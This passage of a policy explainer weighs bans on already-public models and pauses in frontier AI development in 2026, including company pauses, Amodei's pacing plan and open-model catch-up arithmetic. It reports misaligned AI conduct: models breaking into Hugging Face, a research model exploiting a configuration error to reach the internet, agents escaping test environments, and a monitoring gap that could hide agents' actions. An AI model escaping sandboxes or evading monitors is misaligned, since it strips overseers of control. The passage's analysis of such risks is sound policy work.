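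The temporary ban in the middle row is the hardest rule to write into law. Without an end date it would be permanent, but a ban that always ends after two weeks may not give defenders enough time to finish their repairs. The law could set a period of, say, four months and let a regulator extend it only by identifying a specific danger that remains. The first row needs a fixed limit on risk as well as a comparison with existing models, because a series of releases that each add a little risk could together add a lot.

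### A ban on a model that is already public

Tiered release works when a government can reach the developer before it publishes a model. Suppose instead that a Chinese company publishes a dangerous model, people copy it to servers in a dozen countries, and the US bans it a month later. Hugging Face would delete the model, American cloud companies would stop running it, and most businesses would switch to a different one. But criminals who had already downloaded the banned model would keep their copies, and anyone abroad could still find a copy.

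The effect on safety depends on who stops using the model. In an invented example, attackers make 1,000 attempts a year against American companies with the model's help, and 10% succeed, for 100 break-ins. Most of the attackers are abroad or already have the weights, so the ban prevents only 200 attempts:

- If companies' defences stay the same, there are 800 × 10% = 80 break-ins.
- If companies lose a defensive tool and the success rate rises to 12.5%, there are 800 × 12.5% = 100.

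A fairly small loss for defenders would therefore cancel the whole benefit of a ban. Defenders might lose nothing if other models could do the same work, so a ban makes the most sense for a model that is unusually good at attacks and has good substitutes for its other uses.

Tech Policy Press rejects the argument that bans fail because criminals ignore them, noting that governments still outlaw guns and copyright infringement. Copyright is the closer comparison. Enforcement has never eliminated pirated films, but it has made them less convenient, and most people watch legal copies. This is acceptable for films because one more pirated copy does little damage, but even a few remaining users could be too many for a model that could help make a pandemic virus.

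A ban would be more effective against the largest models, because attackers who rent chips in the US to run them would have to go elsewhere. It would hardly affect people who run smaller models on a laptop, or a foreign intelligence agency with its own data centre.

The country where the developer works has a much better chance of stopping a dangerous release, because it can act while one company still has the only copy. Tech Policy Press therefore proposes that the US cooperate with China on narrow dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that it require all models sold in the American market to meet the same safety rules. Developers such as Z.ai, which sells its models through Amazon's cloud, could lose American sales if they refused. China's draft ban on exporting models with strong hacking abilities suggests that the two governments might agree on at least one danger.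 But China could still use such models itself under an export ban, so the ban might protect the US from criminals but not from the Chinese state.

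## The case for and against pausing development

A pause is a deliberate, temporary halt to training, testing or releasing models above some level of capability. It can stop developers from training more capable models, whereas rules on release apply only after a model has been trained. AI companies paused parts of their work several times in 2026, and each decided for itself when to resume. Pauses by closed developers do little about open-weight models, because open-weight developers can use the time to catch up.

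### What stops, who stops and when it ends

A company can stop training a new model, testing it, offering it to customers or publishing its weights, and it can do any of these without the others. Training itself begins with pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and reinforcement learning comes later. A company may pause one stage and continue with the other.

One company can pause alone, several can agree to pause together, or a government can order a pause. In 2026, American officials made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after finding abilities similar to those behind the June restrictions on Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). This government-imposed pause applied only to deployment.

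A pause can end on a set date or when developers meet a safety condition. It is easy to check whether a date has passed, but the danger may be just as great by then. A safety condition ties the restart to the reason for the pause, but somebody has to judge whether developers have met it.

A company can withhold a model's weights without pausing development. Alibaba kept the weights of its latest flagship private, but it can still sell access to that model and train the next one. A company that had stopped all training could also still publish every model it had already finished. People who mainly fear criminals with private copies should therefore care most about publication. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were closed, so people who fear that companies will lose control of their own models should care more about training and testing.

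### The 2023 letter

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* lists Elon Musk, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak among the signatories. Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not sign. Several researchers in AI ethics, including Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, objected that the letter concentrated on hypothetical threats and ignored how people were already misusing AI.

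No leading developer paused, and Musk launched a competing company, xAI, a few months later. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense then. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says the question was always what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people significantly or carry out cyberattacks, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models' weakness is a good reason to doubt that alignment researchers would have gained much from a pause. But the pause proposed in the letter was also meant to give governments time to write rules, and they could have used the six months however weak the models were.

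The institute's next appeal, in 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and the public strongly supported doing so. The ban had no time limit, and under those conditions it could last for decades. More than 50,000 people had signed the appeal by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

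### What companies stopped in 2026

OpenAI's first pause followed the Hugging Face breach. It immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on work that let them execute code. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued, while the largest planned runs stayed on hold. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company insisted the new measures were part of a general tightening as models improve, and not simply a reaction to the breach.

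That summer, Anthropic also halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

OpenAI began its second pause on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and several ways to reach the live internet, which OpenAI then fixed.

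OpenAI itself made the decision to restart. The company said it had found no route to the internet that agents "could trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't rule out a harder route. In a separate review earlier in 2026, the evaluation organisations METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, so for three weeks the public had no confirmation that the pause was over.

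Anthropic's longest pause was a precaution. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had moved pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic will use the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary.

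Anthropic has also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers for detecting misuse. It now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on improving future ones.

| Company and month | What stopped | For how long | Who decides on the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | OpenAI |
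| Anthropic, August | Outside hacking evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, September | Training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next models | At least six weeks | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, by November | General release of new frontier models | Until its classifiers improve | Anthropic |

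These pauses show that companies will stop valuable work for safety reasons. Even Anthropic did so, though in February it had dropped its formal pledge to pause. But nobody outside the companies could have forced them to extend the pauses.

### Appeals for a slower pace

Many people who build frontier models want a way to slow the whole industry. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison later counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy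 time" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* describes the employees' request as one to prepare for future coordination without changing the pace of development now. The employees' letter appeared four days after the Nvidia letter defending open weights, which OpenAI and Google later supported too. Anyone who backs both letters has to explain how a government could control the pace of development once capable weights are public and people anywhere can build on them.

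Amodei went further in September and wrote that companies must slow down. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up AI research, and the Hugging Face breach suggested what a more capable group of misaligned agents might do. He proposed pacing, which he distinguishes from halting. Companies would continue to train models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. The plan has three steps:

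- Each frontier company gives independent evaluators access much like an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law requires it.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and cited Meta's decision to delay one of its own models, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. His position would leave each company to decide when to stop.

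The US and Chinese governments, whose cooperation the plan needs most, were hostile to it. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes Trump's answer that "whoever wins AI wins" and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. China's hostility matters particularly for open weights because most leading open-weight developers are Chinese.

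### What developers and governments could do with the time

A pause gives people time to make existing models safer before more capable ones arrive. OpenAI's September pause is a small example. In 11 days, the company found ways out of its test environments that it had missed, and closed them before resuming training. Not all security work needs a pause, though. Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems by the time Amodei announced the delay.

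Alignment research may need much longer. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, thinks it will take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. Both are guesses about how long an unsolved research problem will take to solve, so neither is a firm basis for setting the length of a pause.

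A pause would also help evaluators. By the time Hong and colleagues published their laboratory trial of novices, newer models had replaced the ones they tested. During a pause, the results of a trial that long could still apply to the best models when it ended. Bengio and colleagues describe a wider "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. A temporary halt partly avoids both errors because it limits the danger while evidence accumulates and doesn't commit anyone to a permanent rule.

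The company pauses of 2026 lasted days or weeks, long enough to repair a test environment but not to pass and enforce a law. A pause meant to give Congress time to legislate would probably have to last a year or more, and the objections to pausing are much stronger at that length.

### Objections to a pause

#### People would wait longer for the benefits

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes AI could help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about AI, a one-year pause could lead to many preventable deaths.

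Supporters of a pause can reply that scientists could still use today's models to design drugs, and that much of the wait for a new medicine comes from trials on people. This argument works better for a short pause than a long one, because the cures Amodei has in mind may depend on models that nobody has trained yet. The benefits lost to a pause therefore depend on how much better those models would be, which also determines how dangerous they would be.

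#### Companies may rush afterwards

A company that stops pretraining for six weeks can recover much of the lost time if its researchers keep looking for better methods and its suppliers keep delivering chips, because it can then train faster when it restarts. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) uses his group's model to estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

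By the same model, Anthropic's 14-day waiting period would have a larger effect if the company kept it up while AI took over AI research. It would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants a law that sets the waiting period at 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. These forecasts are uncertain and come from a group that favours a much longer pause, but they are plausible because a waiting period keeps the newest model out of research, while a delay in pretraining lets the research continue.

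A pause could leave people worse off than steady progress if capabilities jumped when it ended and defenders had no time to adapt. A known end date makes such a jump more likely, because companies can prepare large training runs to start as soon as the pause ends. Stopping capability research as well, or lifting the limits in stages, would reduce the problem.

#### Leading companies may benefit

A pause could also favour the leading companies, since they could keep selling the best models without building better ones. Critics raised a similar worry about Amodei's September essay, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. A pause that applied only above a high level of capability would let smaller companies catch up, but it would create a different problem if they then published their models' weights.

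Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its training delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company had been listed for only 11 days, so the rise may have had other causes, but it weighs against the idea that any restraint is commercially ruinous.

#### Rivals will continue

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that AI developers widely agree that they may soon need to slow down, but that no lab can risk doing so alone. The same problem arises between groups of developers, because those releasing open-weight models might continue even if every closed developer agreed to stop.

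### If open models keep their pace

Suppose the best open models trail the best closed ones by four months, roughly the gap Epoch AI measured. All the leading closed developers then pause development for twelve months, while open developers keep improving their models at the same rate as before. The table shows capability in months of progress, where 0 is the closed leaders' level on the day they pause.

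| Months since the pause began | Closed models | Open models | Closed models if nobody had paused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 8 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 12 | 0 | 8 | 12 |

If open models start four months behind, they catch up with the paused models four months into a 12-month pause and are eight months ahead when it ends. If they start six months behind, they catch up after six months and finish six months ahead.

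In this example, pausing the closed developers doesn't change the column for open models, so anyone can download a model of a given strength just as early as they could without the pause. But within four months, defenders lose the head start that Astral Codex Ten counts on, and from then on nobody can monitor or withdraw the most capable models in the world.

Slowing down instead of stopping doesn't solve this. If the closed developers continue at half speed, open models catch up after eight months, at a level the closed developers would otherwise have reached after four, so the gain is again four months. However the closed developers spread out the delay, they can't gain more time than their lead before open models overtake them.

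Amodei hopes for a delay of a year or two, but says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese developers kept their pace, American companies could gain at most a year, and usually less, by slowing down on their own. A longer delay would require either an agreement with China or a way to slow Chinese developers down.

### If followers depend on leaders

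Open-weight developers might slow down if the leading developers paused, because some of their progress may come from the leaders. One way to catch up is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. The White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5, and OpenAI's *Security* page lists a post from 30 September about disrupting a coordinated distillation campaign. Chinese developers also need advanced chips, many of them designed by American companies.

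The example can allow for this. Let p be the open developers' pace during the pause as a fraction of their normal pace. The closed developers' lead after twelve months, in months of progress, is then:

4 − 12p

- If open developers keep their full pace (p = 1), the result is −8, so they finish eight months ahead.
- If they work at half their normal pace, they finish two months ahead.
- At a quarter of their normal pace, they are still one month behind.

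Closed developers keep a lead only if open developers slow to less than a third of their normal pace. That would require open developers to depend very heavily on distillation, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of an open model's ability comes from it.

A pause in training would also take time to slow developers that depend on closed models. As long as closed developers keep selling access to their existing models, others can learn from those models' answers until they have nearly caught up. A pause in releasing new models would slow them sooner, because it denies them better answers to copy. Anthropic's halt on general releases may therefore do more to slow distillation than its delay in pretraining.

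The limits on chip exports and distillation that Amodei favours could lower p, but they would do so with or without a pause. They would also not restrain American open-weight developers such as Nvidia and Amazon, which have plenty of chips, so a pause would have to bind those companies too.

Lifland would stop AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show Beijing that the US was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown that included China. If China were determined to keep racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. This plan deals with the limit in the example better than a purely American slowdown does. But the time for negotiation would come out of the American lead, and a few months is very little time for rivals to negotiate an arms-control treaty. The hotline for AI incidents that the two governments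 agreed on in September is a start, but it is far from a joint pause.

### Weights that are already public

Even a worldwide halt to training would not make existing open-weight models less dangerous. People could still run Kimi K3, strip its safeguards and share the result. Its users could also get better at attacks during the pause by fine-tuning it or connecting it to better hacking tools, as Vapor Panda did with DeepSeek's model and ARTEX. Fine-tuning takes so little computing power that a pause on large training runs wouldn't cover it.

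A pause could still reduce the harm these models do. Defenders would have time to repair the flaws that current models can find, and a hospital six months behind on its updates would have a chance to catch up before a stronger open model arrived. A pause on publishing stronger weights would be enough for this purpose, though, and would sacrifice much less than a halt to all development, since closed models could continue to improve and help with the repairs.

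### What a coordinated pause would have to verify

The 2023 letter called for a public, verifiable pause that included all the key actors. Each participating company would want proof that the others had stopped, and different kinds of pause require different proof.

A ban on publishing weights is the easiest kind of pause to check, because anyone can see when weights appear online. But outsiders still wouldn't know what developers were training in private, and a developer could prepare a much stronger model during the pause and release it as soon as the ban ended.

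A large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so its data centre is hard to hide. A company can more easily hide what the chips are doing, since it may use the same ones to serve customers, so inspectors would need access to its records and staff. Reinforcement learning and small experiments are harder to detect than pretraining, and a company's use of its newest model to design the next one may leave no sign outside the company.

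Amodei regards embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators could see whether a training run had stopped. METR and Redwood found serious weaknesses at OpenAI, but they hadn't verified the repairs when the company announced that it was training again. This suggests that evaluators in a coordinated pause would also need to be able to check repairs before training restarts, and that somebody would need the power to delay the restart.

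On the day Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, OpenAI proposed that developers agree to limit their models' capabilities and raise the limits only as safeguards improve. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards. OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, or how well a model predicts the next piece of text, along with other evaluations.

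A shared measure would help, but perplexity is a doubtful choice. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Pachocki concedes it is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its figures with internal code, so outsiders can't check them. The proposal also lacks a starting limit, a body to verify compliance and consequences for companies that break the agreement. Amodei would give the state a larger role, with compulsory testing by agencies or licensed third parties and a legal power to block models that pose an unacceptable risk.

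Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models until their safety improves. Inspectors can check compliance with a cap by counting chips and hours, but experts can argue indefinitely about whether a model is safe enough. However, the cap would have to fall over time to have the same effect, because better algorithms let researchers do more with the same chips.

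A twelve-month pause would have to cover every developer less than twelve months behind the leaders, because a developer six months behind that kept working at full pace would overtake them halfway through. Today that includes Moonshot, Z.ai and probably several other Chinese companies that publish their weights. China would have to let inspectors that both countries trusted into those companies, and the US would have to let them into OpenAI and Anthropic.
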